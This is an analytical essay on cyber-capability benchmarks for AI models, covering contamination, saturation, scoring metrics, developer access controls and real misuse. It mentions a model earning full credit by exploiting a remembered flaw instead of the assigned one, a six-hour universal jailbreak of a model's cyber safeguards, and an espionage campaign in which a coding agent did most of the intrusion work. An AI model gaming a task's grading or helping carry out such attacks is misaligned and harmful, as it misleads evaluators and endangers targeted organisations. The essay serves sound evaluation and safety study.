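In a capture-the-flag challenge, the organisers choose the target. Players know that the system has a weakness, that somebody can exploit it within the time limit, and what counts as success. In Cybench, every task is guaranteed to have a solution. A real attacker has to decide which organisation to attack and which of its thousands of machines to examine, and may spend weeks on one that has no usable flaw. Knowing when to give up is a large part of that job, but a test with only solvable tasks always penalizes giving up.

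Most challenges also test one skill at a time. A real intrusion takes dozens of steps across several machines, and an attacker who fails at one of them may get no further. If a model succeeded at each step 95% of the time and couldn't retry, it would complete 20 steps only about 36% of the time. Retries would raise that figure a great deal, so nobody can calculate the chance of a complete attack from a CTF score. AISI built its cyber ranges partly to measure that chance.

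An ordinary CTF also has no defenders to watch the logs, disconnect the intruder or repair the flaw during the attack. A model can try a thousand passwords without consequence, but doing so on a company's network might alert defenders and end the attack. A model can therefore earn a perfect score with methods that would get it caught on a real network.

Real systems are also messier than puzzles. In one of the network-defence contests, logging in to a particular server played an animation of an aquarium drawn in text characters. A human would have ignored it, but the text filled Claude's working memory and the model lost track of what it was doing, so it could never use that server.

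Not all of these omissions make CTFs overstate danger. A CTF player usually works alone on a problem designed to be hard, while criminals often get in through an old flaw that the victim never fixed. A skilled attacker can also choose the target and handle stealth, leaving the model to write the exploit. For that kind of help, skill at isolated technical steps may be most of what matters.

### Reading a perfect score

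A score of 1.00 on Cybench could mean that the test is no longer informative. Its solutions are public, its tasks are few, and developers can train models on thousands of similar puzzles. David Slater, a co-founder of the AI security company Armadin, told Axios (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*) that his company's agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, using extra training and human expertise. He said the company considered those benchmarks "useless" by late 2025. Armadin sells more realistic testing, so he has an interest in dismissing them. But if a small company can reach a top score with a month of work, the score may partly measure whether a developer has done that work.

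The other reading is that the models have become good at hacking and the puzzles are now too easy for them. A model can't guess a flag, so unless it has seen the solution, it has to find the weakness and make the exploit work. The live contests and AISI's own tasks both point to large, real gains. Some CTF players regard an AI's solution as counterfeit because it skips the struggle through which people learn. That is a fair complaint about a contest, but a real attack does the same harm whether or not the attacker learned anything.

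The second reading fits the evidence better, as long as it is limited to the skills CTFs test. Leaked solutions might explain a few points of a Cybench score, but they can't explain success on new challenges. Practice with the format could explain more, and live contests can't rule that out. The contests support the claim that models have real skill at self-contained hacking problems, but they don't show how far that skill carries over to a defended network.

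The first reading is still right about what the test can do now. Thirty-five tasks are too few to show that a model never fails. If Mythos Preview were unable to solve 8% of all challenges of this kind, it would still have about a 5% chance of solving all 35 in a random sample. The test also cannot show how far a model's ability exceeds the difficulty of the hardest task. In the item response formula given earlier, with *a* set to 1, a model whose ability is 5 units above a task's difficulty fails about once in 150 attempts, and one 8 units above fails about once in 3,000. With ten attempts each, both would probably score 100%.

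For example, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both have perfect scores on Cybench, but on CyberGym, which uses flaws from real software, Anthropic measured 0.67 for Opus 4.6 and 0.83 for Mythos Preview.

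## Old vulnerabilities against new ones in exploit-writing tests

Testers who had run out of hard puzzles turned to real software. When a project fixes a security flaw in public code, the old version usually stays available, so a tester can give a model that version and ask the model to attack it. The flaw is then a programming mistake that nobody planted.

An attacker needs to find a flaw and write an exploit for it. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an analysis by the AI research organisation Epoch AI, treats these as separate skills. CyberGym, ExploitBench and ExploitGym all tell the model about the flaw, so they provide little evidence of whether it could have found an unknown one.

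### What the model gets and what earns points

CyberGym contains 1,507 past flaws in real projects, all found by a Google service that feeds programs malformed input to make them fail. In the usual setting, the model gets a description of the flaw and the source code from before the repair. It must produce an input that crashes the unrepaired program but not the repaired one. Crashing a program falls far short of taking control of it, so CyberGym covers an early part of exploit writing.

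ExploitBench covers more of the work but uses far fewer flaws, 41 in all, from V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model gets the source code, a short description of the flaw, the fix, working copies of the engine from before and after the fix, and debugging tools. A grader then checks for 16 steps. The lowest is reaching the faulty code, and the highest is arbitrary code execution, making the program run whatever code the attacker chooses. The model has five attempts at each flaw, and a step counts if any attempt achieves it. Code execution earns all 16 steps at once. A model that achieves code execution on half of the flaws and eight steps on each of the others scores 75%.

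ExploitGym gives no partial credit. It has 898 flaws in V8, the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) and ordinary programs, though OpenAI used an updated version with 869. For each flaw, the model gets a description and an input that triggers it, and must exploit the flaw to run code that retrieves a secret string. An AI judge also checks that the model used the intended flaw. The benchmark's builders did not select the flaws for being exploitable. They told Epoch AI that 60–70% probably are, so a perfect model might score only about 65%.

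### CyberGym's ceiling

*Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a post by the security company depthfirst, reports that Claude Sonnet 4 scored 17.9% on CyberGym, the highest of any single model when the benchmark came out in June 2025. Claude Mythos Preview scored 83.1% in April 2026, and several companies have since claimed more than 90%. Anthropic had dropped the test by July 2026.

The test has 1,507 items, so chance moves a score of 83% by only about one percentage point. But a large test can still have faulty items. Epoch AI, which combines about fifteen cyber tests into one index, found that roughly 5% of this test's descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, so it treats 95% as the maximum score.

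Epoch AI suspects that the practical ceiling is lower still. Anthropic reported that the best models crash the program more than 95% of the time if any crash counts. Some of those crashes come from a different flaw that the repair didn't fix, so they score no points. The prompt doesn't make clear that the model must use only the flaw in the description, so a model can lose points by misreading the assignment even if it can do the task.

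depthfirst found similar problems, including descriptions that don't match the repair, and concludes that a difference between 90% and 95% may reflect tuning to the benchmark more than security skill. The company has built its own replacement for internal use, so it isn't a neutral judge, but its complaint agrees with Epoch AI's.

Scores below the ceiling can be uncertain too. Epoch AI lists Opus 4.6's CyberGym score as 74% rather than 67%, based on a later note in Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.7. The revision reduces Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 from 16 percentage points to nine.

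### One hundred per cent against thirty-nine

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says it was concerned about contamination, so it built an internal version of the test from 20 high-severity V8 flaws disclosed between June and August. Astra's knowledge ends on 30 April 2026, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better*, so its training data shouldn't include the published accounts of those flaws.

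OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives scores on both versions for Astra and for GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous best model for cyber work.

| Model | ExploitBench, 41 older flaws | Internal version, 20 new flaws |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5%, or 11.5% with fewer limits |

Sol has two scores on the new flaws because the test allowed each run only 300 turns. OpenAI calls the 5.5% an artefact of that cap, which real customers wouldn't face, and says that Sol reached 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. The same model's score therefore more than doubled under looser limits. OpenAI gives no matching second figure for Astra, so comparing Astra's 39.0% with Sol's 11.5% may slightly favour Sol.

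The two columns almost certainly use different metrics. OpenAI describes the original test's 16 steps and says it pooled five attempts. For the new test, it refers to "arbitrary code-execution rates" but doesn't say how many attempts each model had or how it combined them.

The three scores also fit pass-or-fail grading better than a count of completed steps. Twenty flaws with 16 steps each make 320 steps. Completing 124 of them would score 38.8% and completing 125 would score 39.1%, so no number of steps gives 39.0%, and none gives 5.5% or 11.5% either. The scores do match 78, 11 and 23 successes in 200 pass-or-fail attempts. Ten attempts at each flaw would make 200, as would five attempts at each flaw against each of two targets. This is an inference from rounded numbers, but it agrees with OpenAI's wording.

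### Why Astra's score fell

The change of metric could explain much of the 61-point drop. On the original test, Astra needed to succeed only once in five attempts at each flaw. If all 41 flaws were equally hard and Astra succeeded on 56% of single attempts, it would solve any given flaw at least once in five attempts 98% of the time and have an even chance of a perfect score. Astra could then score 100% under the old metric and 56% under the new one.

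Astra's real success rate on the old flaws was probably well above 56%, since it also got a perfect score with less reasoning. If the 20 new flaws were all equally hard and Astra succeeded on 39% of attempts, it would solve about 92% of them at least once in five attempts. If it always solved the same few and never the rest, it would solve only about 40% in five attempts. OpenAI has the individual runs, so it could report where Astra falls in that range.

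The new flaws may also be harder to exploit, or even impossible. OpenAI warns that some of the 20 may not permit code execution under the test's conditions, so 100% may be out of reach. If five of them did not, the maximum score would be 75%, and Astra would have got 52% of that maximum. According to Epoch AI, experts knew or strongly suspected that each of the original 41 flaws allowed code execution. The targets also differ, since the new test includes official Chrome releases for Linux, while the original uses the engine without the rest of the browser.

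OpenAI was concerned that contamination was the explanation, and it has one example. In one ExploitBench task, Astra was given a V8 flaw from 2023 and failed to exploit it. It then recalled another V8 flaw, published in 2024, worked out how to exploit that one, and achieved code execution. ExploitBench gives full credit for code execution, so Astra could get a perfect mark for a flaw it had failed to exploit. ExploitGym's judge is meant to reject such solutions.

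The example shows that memory helped, but not how often. Astra still had to build an attack from the flaw it recalled. Many companies run outdated software, and a criminal could attack them the same way, so some of the recall that makes this score a poor measure of skill on new flaws is also dangerous.

A small sample can't explain the drop, but it makes the 39.0% imprecise. Repeated attempts at one flaw are not independent, so the number of flaws matters more than the number of attempts. If Astra always or never succeeds on a given flaw, the standard error with 20 flaws is about 11 percentage points. A different 20 flaws from the same period could plausibly have given a score from the high teens to about 60%.

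The drop has at least three plausible causes, and OpenAI's published figures don't separate them. OpenAI could easily remove the effect of the metric by counting how many single attempts at the 41 old flaws ended in code execution. Separating contamination from difficulty would be harder. Older language models served as a control for the arithmetic problems in GSM1k, but models that predate V8 flaws from 2023 would be too weak to exploit either set. The best substitute may be to have human specialists attempt some flaws from each set, with the same tools and time limits.

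Until someone does this, describing Astra's 100% as 39% skill and 61% memory would be a mistake. But the two scores show that a perfect result on the old flaws did not guarantee success on new ones.

### The gap between the models widened

Astra also beat Sol on flaws that neither model could remember, and its relative lead grew. It scored about 1.3 times as high as Sol on the original test and 3.4 times as high on the new one, or seven times as high if Sol's capped score is used. If Astra had beaten Sol on ExploitBench mainly by remembering more, its lead should have shrunk on the new test.

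The first of these ratios may understate Astra's lead because Astra had reached the top of the original test. OpenAI's other cyber tests can show whether the pattern extends beyond this benchmark.

SEC-Bench Pro uses 183 past flaws in two JavaScript engines. Sandbox Bench is an internal set of 22 challenges involving the kind of software OpenAI uses to contain its models. All but one of its flaws were unknown to the public, so no model could have read about those. FrontierCyber, from the security company Irregular, consists of attacks on current products with no planted flaws.

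| Test | Material | Astra | Sol | Astra ÷ Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-Bench Pro | 183 older flaws | 85.4% | 79.1% | 1.1 |
| ExploitBench | 41 older flaws | 100% | 78.5% | 1.3 |
| ExploitGym | 869 older flaws | 42.4% | 30.3% | 1.4 |
| FrontierCyber | 226 challenges on current products | 38% | 15% | 2.5 |
| ExploitBench, internal version | 20 new flaws | 39.0% | 11.5% | 3.4 |
| Sandbox Bench | 22 challenges, nearly all with unknown flaws | 45.5% | 4.5% | 10 |

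Sandbox Bench is tiny, and its ratio of ten comes from ten successes against one. Still, Astra's lead is larger on all three tests with newer material than on any of the three with older flaws.

Saturation explains this for ExploitBench but not for ExploitGym, where both models score well below even a 65% ceiling. There, the reason may be that both models remember how to exploit some of the same old flaws. Suppose two models each remember how to exploit 20 of 100 old flaws, and by skill alone can exploit 30 and 10 of the remaining 80. They score 50 and 30, so one looks 1.7 times as good as the other. On new flaws of equal difficulty, it would look three times as good. Contamination would then have hidden part of the progress from Sol to Astra, although people usually worry that it exaggerates progress.

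ExploitGym gives every model an input that triggers the flaw, which could have a similar effect because it may help weaker models more. These explanations can't be distinguished using the table, but either way, someone who had seen only the older tests would have underestimated the improvement.

OpenAI gives a score of 70% for Claude Opus 5 on the original 41 flaws but lists no Claude or Gemini score on the new ones, so nobody can yet tell whether other companies' models would keep more or less of their scores on new flaws than Astra did.

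SRE-Bench was designed to avoid contamination, but it already has almost no room left to measure improvement. Models must work out what a program does without its source code, in 262 tasks based on 19 programs that the test's builders wrote privately. Given four attempts, Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks and Sol 68.7%. Keeping test material private can protect it from leaks, but it doesn't keep the tasks difficult as models improve.

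### Flaws that nobody had found

While trying to exploit the disclosed flaws in the new ExploitBench, Astra discovered two flaws that nobody had reported and used them in its attacks. OpenAI says it is disclosing both to the software's maintainers. Astra can't have learned about these flaws from a published account, and a model without real skill would be very unlikely to find and use them by luck. The two discoveries are therefore stronger evidence that Astra has the capability than the 39.0% score, which doesn't include them.

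They also show how a test can underrate the most capable models. The internal version tests whether a model can exploit each specified flaw, but OpenAI hasn't said how it graded attacks that combined a specified flaw with an unknown one. If a strict grader had rejected these attacks, the model would have lost points for doing something more dangerous than the task required.

FrontierCyber tests this kind of discovery directly. It gives the model a security objective on real software or hardware, and the model may have to find a new flaw or exploit a known one in a realistic set-up. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included finding new flaws in a widely used database system and a modern phone.

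| Difficulty predicted by Irregular | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Irregular's difficulty predictions don't match how the models did. Sol did slightly better on "hard" challenges than on "easy" ones, and Astra did better on "hard" than on "medium". Astra's zero in the last row is weak evidence that it can't solve Elite-level challenges, because there are only seven of them, and a model with a 20% chance of solving each would fail all seven about one time in five. The evidence is weaker still because the difficulty labels were unreliable at other levels.

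Irregular's assessment is an outside check but not an entirely independent one, because Irregular worked with OpenAI on it. Irregular also found that Astra was hardly better than Sol at evading detection, which OpenAI's exploit-writing tests couldn't have shown. On a set of smaller exercises, Astra averaged 100% in finding and exploiting flaws, up from Sol's 85%, but only 52% in evading detection, against Sol's 51%.

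Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, meaning one with all of its usual defences in place. In one browser attack that worked, for example, the testers had switched off the sandbox, a barrier that contains a compromised part of the browser. In OpenAI's own laboratory test, its experts gave Astra the source code of a hardened browser, up to 64 helper agents and no hints. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours, but the experts found that the browser build lacked some of the protections in the public release. Astra spent 12 more hours adapting the attack to the public release, and it worked.

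Both findings can be true if Astra needed more time, more agents or an easier target than Irregular gave it. OpenAI's result is the one relevant to its Critical threshold, which concerns working attacks on unknown flaws in hardened systems. But OpenAI chose the targets and hasn't named them, and a few successes don't show how often Astra would fail.

Tests of later models have moved further away from old flaws. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) introduces Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI ran it with the models' cyber safeguards off. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs, GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 that weren't cut short, and Sol never finished. A set-up mistake had given the models more access to internal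 systems than AISI intended, though no login details. The runs therefore show what the models can do once they are partly inside a network, but not whether they could have got in.

Success rates on Zero Energy, which was AISI's hardest range, can't separate the two Astra models, but cost still does. Mathur gives a median of $168 per successful run for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for its predecessor. The lower cost is a real increase in capability for an attacker with a fixed budget, and a table of success rates would not show it.

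Unknown flaws in live software are the newest material a tester can use. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a model the company had trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that researchers used it to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, all of which its maker, Mozilla, classed as high-severity. They also developed working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. People guided that work, and the reported totals don't include the number of attempts, so nobody can calculate a success rate from them to compare with Astra's 39.0%.

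## When the dangerous skill is also the product

Attackers and defenders do much of the same work. Both have to find a flaw in a program and work out whether anyone could exploit it. The defender then repairs the flaw, while the attacker uses it. The 81 Firefox flaws that researchers found with GPT-6 Cyber would have been valuable to criminals as well as to Mozilla.

Security customers want exploits as well as lists of suspicious code. A company may have hundreds of crash reports but time to fix only a few bugs. Working exploits, called proofs of concept, show which bugs are urgent.

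Ordinary coding practice also builds the skill. A programmer who fixes a bug often writes a regression test, which fails on the old version of the program and passes on the repaired one. CyberGym's tasks have almost the same form. A developer could therefore raise a model's CyberGym score by training it to write better regression tests for customers, without intending to improve its hacking.

Fewer customers need a model that can hide from a company's security staff, so commercial training may build that skill more slowly. This would fit Irregular's result that Astra was clearly better than Sol at finding and exploiting flaws but hardly better at evading detection.

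### One score on a launch page

In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports the model's 100% score on ExploitBench as evidence of what malicious users could do with it. In the second paragraph of the launch page, OpenAI uses the same score to promote the model, alongside its results in mathematics and abstract reasoning. OpenAI repeats the score further down the page in a passage on the extent of Astra's cyber abilities, just after stating that the model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold.

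This isn't dishonest, but advertising affects which numbers people notice. The only claim about the 20 newer flaws in the launch page's text is that Astra did substantially better than Sol, and the 39.0% appears in a table near the end. A safety official needs that figure at least as much as the more prominent one.

The table also lists Claude Opus 5 at 70% on ExploitBench, which matches a figure from Anthropic. But Anthropic counted the steps that Opus 5 reached across three randomly chosen runs at each flaw, while OpenAI pooled five runs for its own models. Extra runs can only add steps. Opus 5 averaged 63% of the steps in a single run and 70% over three, so it would probably score a little higher over five. It would still be well behind Astra, but anyone using the table to compare the two models' risks would slightly underrate Opus 5.

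Advertising gives developers a reason not to hide what a model can do. A company that reported results from its weakest checkpoint to avoid adding safeguards would sell less to security teams. OpenAI's launch page gives the highest score across all effort settings, which a cautious tester would also want.

But a company can also advertise its restraint. When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public, critics suspected that the company was short of computing power, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. By itself, a decision to restrict a model is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous the model is.

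### Selling to approved defenders

In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, under which it released Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyber defenders and companies that maintain critical software. It planned to release models of this class more broadly once it had tried new safeguards on weaker models.

Claude Opus 4.7, released a week later, was the first of those weaker models. Its filters block high-risk requests, but security professionals can apply for exemptions through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. They might do so for penetration testing, for example, where a customer pays them to attack its systems. With Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic began splitting its models into public Fable versions and restricted Mythos versions.

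The filters on Opus 5 separate tasks that mostly help defenders from tasks that mostly help attackers. Anyone may use the model to look for flaws in source code, but Anthropic blocks the same search in compiled programs, the form in which companies usually ship software. It also blocks penetration testing and exploit writing. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* reports that Anthropic expected these filters to intervene about 85% less often than those on Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, blocked requests go to the older Opus 4.8.

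This division makes sense for private software, because the owner has the source code and an attacker usually doesn't. Mowshowitz observes in *Claude Opus 5* that it favours companies that share only compiled programs. It gives much less protection to open-source software, since attackers can read that code too.

OpenAI's equivalent programme is called Daybreak. At launch, Astra reviewed and patched code for ordinary customers but would not write proof-of-concept exploits. OpenAI planned to expand access through Daybreak over the following weeks and loosen the safeguards, so that defenders could also check whether flaws were exploitable, analyse malware and build tools to detect attacks.

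### What happens after a threshold

When OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra in August 2026, it said it aimed to continue development safely. In September, it declared that Astra had reached the threshold and began releasing it to customers with exploit writing blocked. By November, it had trained GPT-6 Cyber specifically for security work.

Anthropic also kept improving its models' cyber skills. Its September models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any models it had released by then. Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost every cyber test in its system card. Later that month, Opus 5.5 became the first Opus model to launch with safeguards of a similar class to those on Fable 5.1.

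So in practice, when a model has reached a cyber threshold, the developer has changed who can use the skill and how closely it guards it, but has kept building the skill. This policy is defensible if defenders get the skill first and use it. But safety then depends heavily on the access controls, which a capability score doesn't measure.

Those controls can fail. AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It got past the safeguards on every malicious cyber request in the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version, The Decoder reports.

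Restricting a model also does less good if a rival sells a similar one. GPT-5.5 was available in ChatGPT while Mythos Preview was still restricted, yet the two did about equally well in AISI's cyber tests. GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a company network in two of ten attempts, and Mythos Preview in three of ten.

Governments can change access too. Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for a time in June because the Trump administration was concerned about foreign nationals using them, according to SecurityWeek.

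### A model without cyber training

A model could become dangerous without deliberate training in hacking if commercial work builds that skill as a side effect. Opus 5 is the best available example. Anthropic says it did not deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks and attributes its skill at them to general improvements. Anthropic's tests compare Opus 5 with the earlier Opus 4.8 and the stronger Mythos 5, all with safeguards off.

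In the table, the last column gives the share of the distance from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 that Opus 5 covered.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share of the gap covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with any success | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% | 99% |
| ExploitBench, full exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| Firefox 147, full exploits in 250 runs | 22 | 131 | 221 | 55% |
| CyScenarioBench, challenges completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |
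| OSS-Fuzz, targets with a complete exploit | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |

OSS-Fuzz gives the model about 830 starting points in open-source software, with no hint about where a flaw might be. In the Firefox 147 test, the model starts from known crashes and tries to turn one into an exploit against a part of the browser with some defences removed. CyScenarioBench, built by Irregular, simulates multi-stage attacks, with monitoring and employees who vary in how careful they are.

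The ExploitBench figures count successful runs rather than distinct flaws exploited. Each model had five runs at each of 41 flaws in two versions of the test, for a total of 410 runs. Opus 5 succeeded in 24% of its runs, Mythos 5 in 32% and Opus 4.8 in about 0.5%.

On this evidence, Opus 5 is almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but considerably worse at exploiting them. The gap in exploitation also depends on how long the models have to work. Mowshowitz points out in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 on ExploitGym when both had two hours but fell behind when they had six.

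On AISI's cyber ranges, however, an early version of Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5. It completed *The Last Ones*, a simulated company network, in eight of ten attempts. On *Doing Life*, a similar network with basic defences, it reached step 22 of 23, further than any earlier model, but it averaged fewer steps than the Mythos models.

The difference probably comes from what the tests require. AISI's ranges contain common weaknesses such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, so a model can make a lot of progress by planning well and trying again after mistakes. General training improves both. Writing a new browser exploit takes more specialised knowledge. AISI concludes that Opus 5 can attack small company networks with weak security once it is inside.

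### Why this isn't an experiment

To measure the effect of cyber training, Anthropic would have to train the same model twice, once with cyber exercises and once without. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 differ in other ways too. Mythos models are larger, and in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* Mowshowitz attributes the unusually strong general results of Mythos Preview partly to its size. That Mythos 5 had targeted cyber training is only an inference from Anthropic's remarks about the models that didn't.

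It is also unclear what "not deliberately trained" means. Opus 5 learned to program, and learning to program well involves a lot of debugging. It also trained partly on text generated by other models, and any that were good at hacking might have passed on some of that skill without anyone intending it.

Opus 4.8 is also an imperfect baseline. Anthropic had experimented with holding back the cyber skill of Opus 4.7, the previous model. If any of that restraint carried over into Opus 4.8, the rise from 2 exploits to 99 overstates how much general training added.

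Memorization may also have helped Opus 5 on ExploitBench, because the flaws in that test already had published fixes and the model's knowledge extends to May 2026. Memorization is less likely to explain the OSS-Fuzz results, since that test uses fully patched software and gives the model no clues about a particular flaw.

Anthropic says it didn't optimize Claude Sonnet 5 for cyber either, yet the model produced no full exploits on ExploitBench and completed only 3.3% of the CyScenarioBench challenges. So we can infer little about how dangerous a model is from the absence of targeted training, since two models without it scored 0 and 99.

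Despite these problems, the jump in scores from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is hard to reconcile with the claim that such gains reflect narrow skill at the test. If Anthropic's account of its training is accurate, deliberate practice on exploit exercises can't explain the rise, and a developer can't stay below a cyber threshold just by leaving hacking out of its training.

### An attempt to hold the skill back

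Anthropic did once report, when announcing the public release of Opus 4.7, that it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities during training. Quartz (2026) took this to mean a reduction relative to Mythos Preview. It could equally mean relative to the model's other skills, which would be a more interesting achievement because the model would still program well while being bad at hacking.

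It is unclear whether this worked. Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, which reviews the system card, reports that Opus 4.7 scored 73% on CyberGym and Opus 4.6 scored 74%. On the Firefox test, Opus 4.7 wrote a full exploit in 1.2% of runs (three runs) and Opus 4.6 in 0.8% (two runs). But Opus 4.7 made partial progress in 45.2% of runs, up from 22.8% for Opus 4.6. A later card from Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7 made at least partial progress in 35.2% of runs, still well above Opus 4.6.

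These scores don't show a fall, but the effort could still have reduced Opus 4.7's cyber ability. Opus 4.7 was a notably better programmer than Opus 4.6, so it might have improved more at cyber tasks without the effort. Checking this would require scores from a version of Opus 4.7 trained without it. The next model, Opus 4.8, wrote full Firefox exploits in 8.8% of runs, so any effect on the Opus line was short-lived.

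Filters lowered the scores far more than training did. With safeguards on, Opus 4.7's CyberGym score fell from 73.1% to 7.1%, and Opus 4.8's fell from 78.8% to 1.0%, so the more capable model scored lower. The safeguarded scores are useful for judging what an ordinary customer can get out of a model, but they would be seriously misleading about what someone who stole the model could do with it.

### Hazard scores and general ability

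Researchers had noticed the link between hazard and general progress well before these models. In "Safetywashing" (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues collected many language models' scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding. They used principal component analysis, which finds the scale along which the models differ most, to give each model a single score for general capability. Then they checked how closely scores on various safety benchmarks correlated with it.

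One of those benchmarks was WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone develop biological, chemical or cyber weapons. More capable models strongly tended to know more of the hazardous answers. The title refers to the opposite case, in which a company presents general progress as safety progress because its models do better on a "safety" test that mostly measures capability.

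The models in that study are long out of date, but AISI takes a similar view of current ones. After GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview, AISI described their cyber skill as a by-product of broader gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding, according to The Decoder. That could explain why two companies reached the same level within a short time, but so could heavy training on cyber tasks at both. Opus 5 is therefore better evidence for AISI's view than GPT-5.5.

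General ability can be strongly linked to dangerous skill across many models and still not predict which of the best models is most dangerous. OpenAI's launch table gives five recent models' scores on both ExploitGym and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines a range of general tests.

| Model | Intelligence Index | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.7 | 30.4% |
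| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1 | 22.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62.1 | 28.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.2 | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.9 | 30.3% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.2, on a scale from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order). Five models are far too few to establish a negative relationship, and the ExploitGym scores may come from different set-ups. But the general index would have been a poor guide here, since Astra is second from bottom on it and has by far the highest ExploitGym score.

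We would expect this if general ability roughly sets a model's cyber score, and specialised training, size and other choices account for the remaining differences. General ability matters most when comparing models that range from weak to strong, but the other factors matter more among models within five points of each other. Developers therefore can't replace a cyber suite with a general benchmark, even if the two are closely correlated over several years of models.

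### Does selling the skill spoil the test?

One worry is that developers training a commercial model will aim for a high score on the test suite. A perfect score would help promote the model in a launch announcement, and a developer can pursue it by training on old browser flaws similar to those in the test.

On the other hand, when a developer trains a model on the real task because customers pay for it, a high score more accurately reflects the model's ability.

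Both can happen at once because advertising a score and selling a skill reward developers for different things. A developer needs only a high score to advertise a model, but customers who buy it for security work run it on their own software and will notice if the model finds no flaws. Their use therefore provides a check that the scores published at launch don't, although outsiders rarely see the results.

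The evidence suggests that recent models' cyber skills have really improved, although Astra's headline score of 100% overstated its ability. Astra's lead over Sol widened on newer material, and Opus 5 improved enormously without, according to Anthropic, any exercises aimed at such tests.

This argument only helps with ruling a capability in, because commercial training doesn't make a saturated suite any better at ruling one out. Outsiders would benefit from knowing which models had targeted cyber training and how much. Even Anthropic's brief statement about Opus 5 lets readers interpret that model's scores with more confidence than the scores alone would.

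### Biology products

Biology has the same overlap, though a narrower one. Drug companies would pay for many of the biological skills that AI developers test. OpenAI's launch table for Astra includes GeneBench Pro, LifeSciBench and MedChemBench. In the system card for Opus 5, Anthropic uses tests of RNA design and the packaging of viral shells used in gene therapy as evidence about novel weapons. It reports protein design and laboratory protocols in a later chapter on capabilities.

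The overlap is greatest for CB-2, since designing a new molecule takes similar skills whether it is meant to cure or to harm. It is much smaller for some of the CB-1 tests. Few customers need a model that can plan how to acquire a dangerous virus or get DNA orders past a screening system, so developers have little commercial reason to train for those tasks.

A biological design is also further from a usable weapon than an exploit is from a cyberattack. An exploit is code that an attacker can run at once, and a tester can check within minutes whether it works. A biological design still has to work in a laboratory, which can take months and practical skill. Commercial training may therefore raise scores on design tests long before anyone knows whether the designs would work.

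## Did cyber test results foretell what models did?

Cyberattacks leave traces, and victims or AI companies sometimes publish what they find, so readers can compare what developers concluded from their tests with what happened later. Here, a warning counts as given if testers recognised an ability before it appeared outside testing, late if they recognised it only afterwards, and missed if they had concluded that models lacked it. There are too few cases to calculate a success rate, and several are public only because the company or institute involved chose to disclose them.

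### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the espionage campaign

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September 2025. In the system card, Anthropic reported that feedback from its red teamers suggested the model was "unable to conduct mostly-autonomous or advanced cyber operations". It concluded that AI models could not yet substantially increase the number or scale of catastrophic cyber events.

The most realistic tests behind that judgement were cyber ranges developed with Carnegie Mellon University, each a simulated network of 25 to 50 machines. The model had to break in, move between machines and copy out critical data. Sonnet 4.5 got some of this data on a type of 30-machine network where every earlier Claude model had failed. But no model got any data on five other ranges, which Anthropic took as evidence of a critical gap in the ability to run an attack from start to finish. Sonnet 4.5 also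 scored close to zero on the hardest challenges Anthropic had developed with Irregular.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published on 13 November 2025, described an operation by a group that the company says was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimates from the volume and timing of requests that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and exploring the network behind it, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

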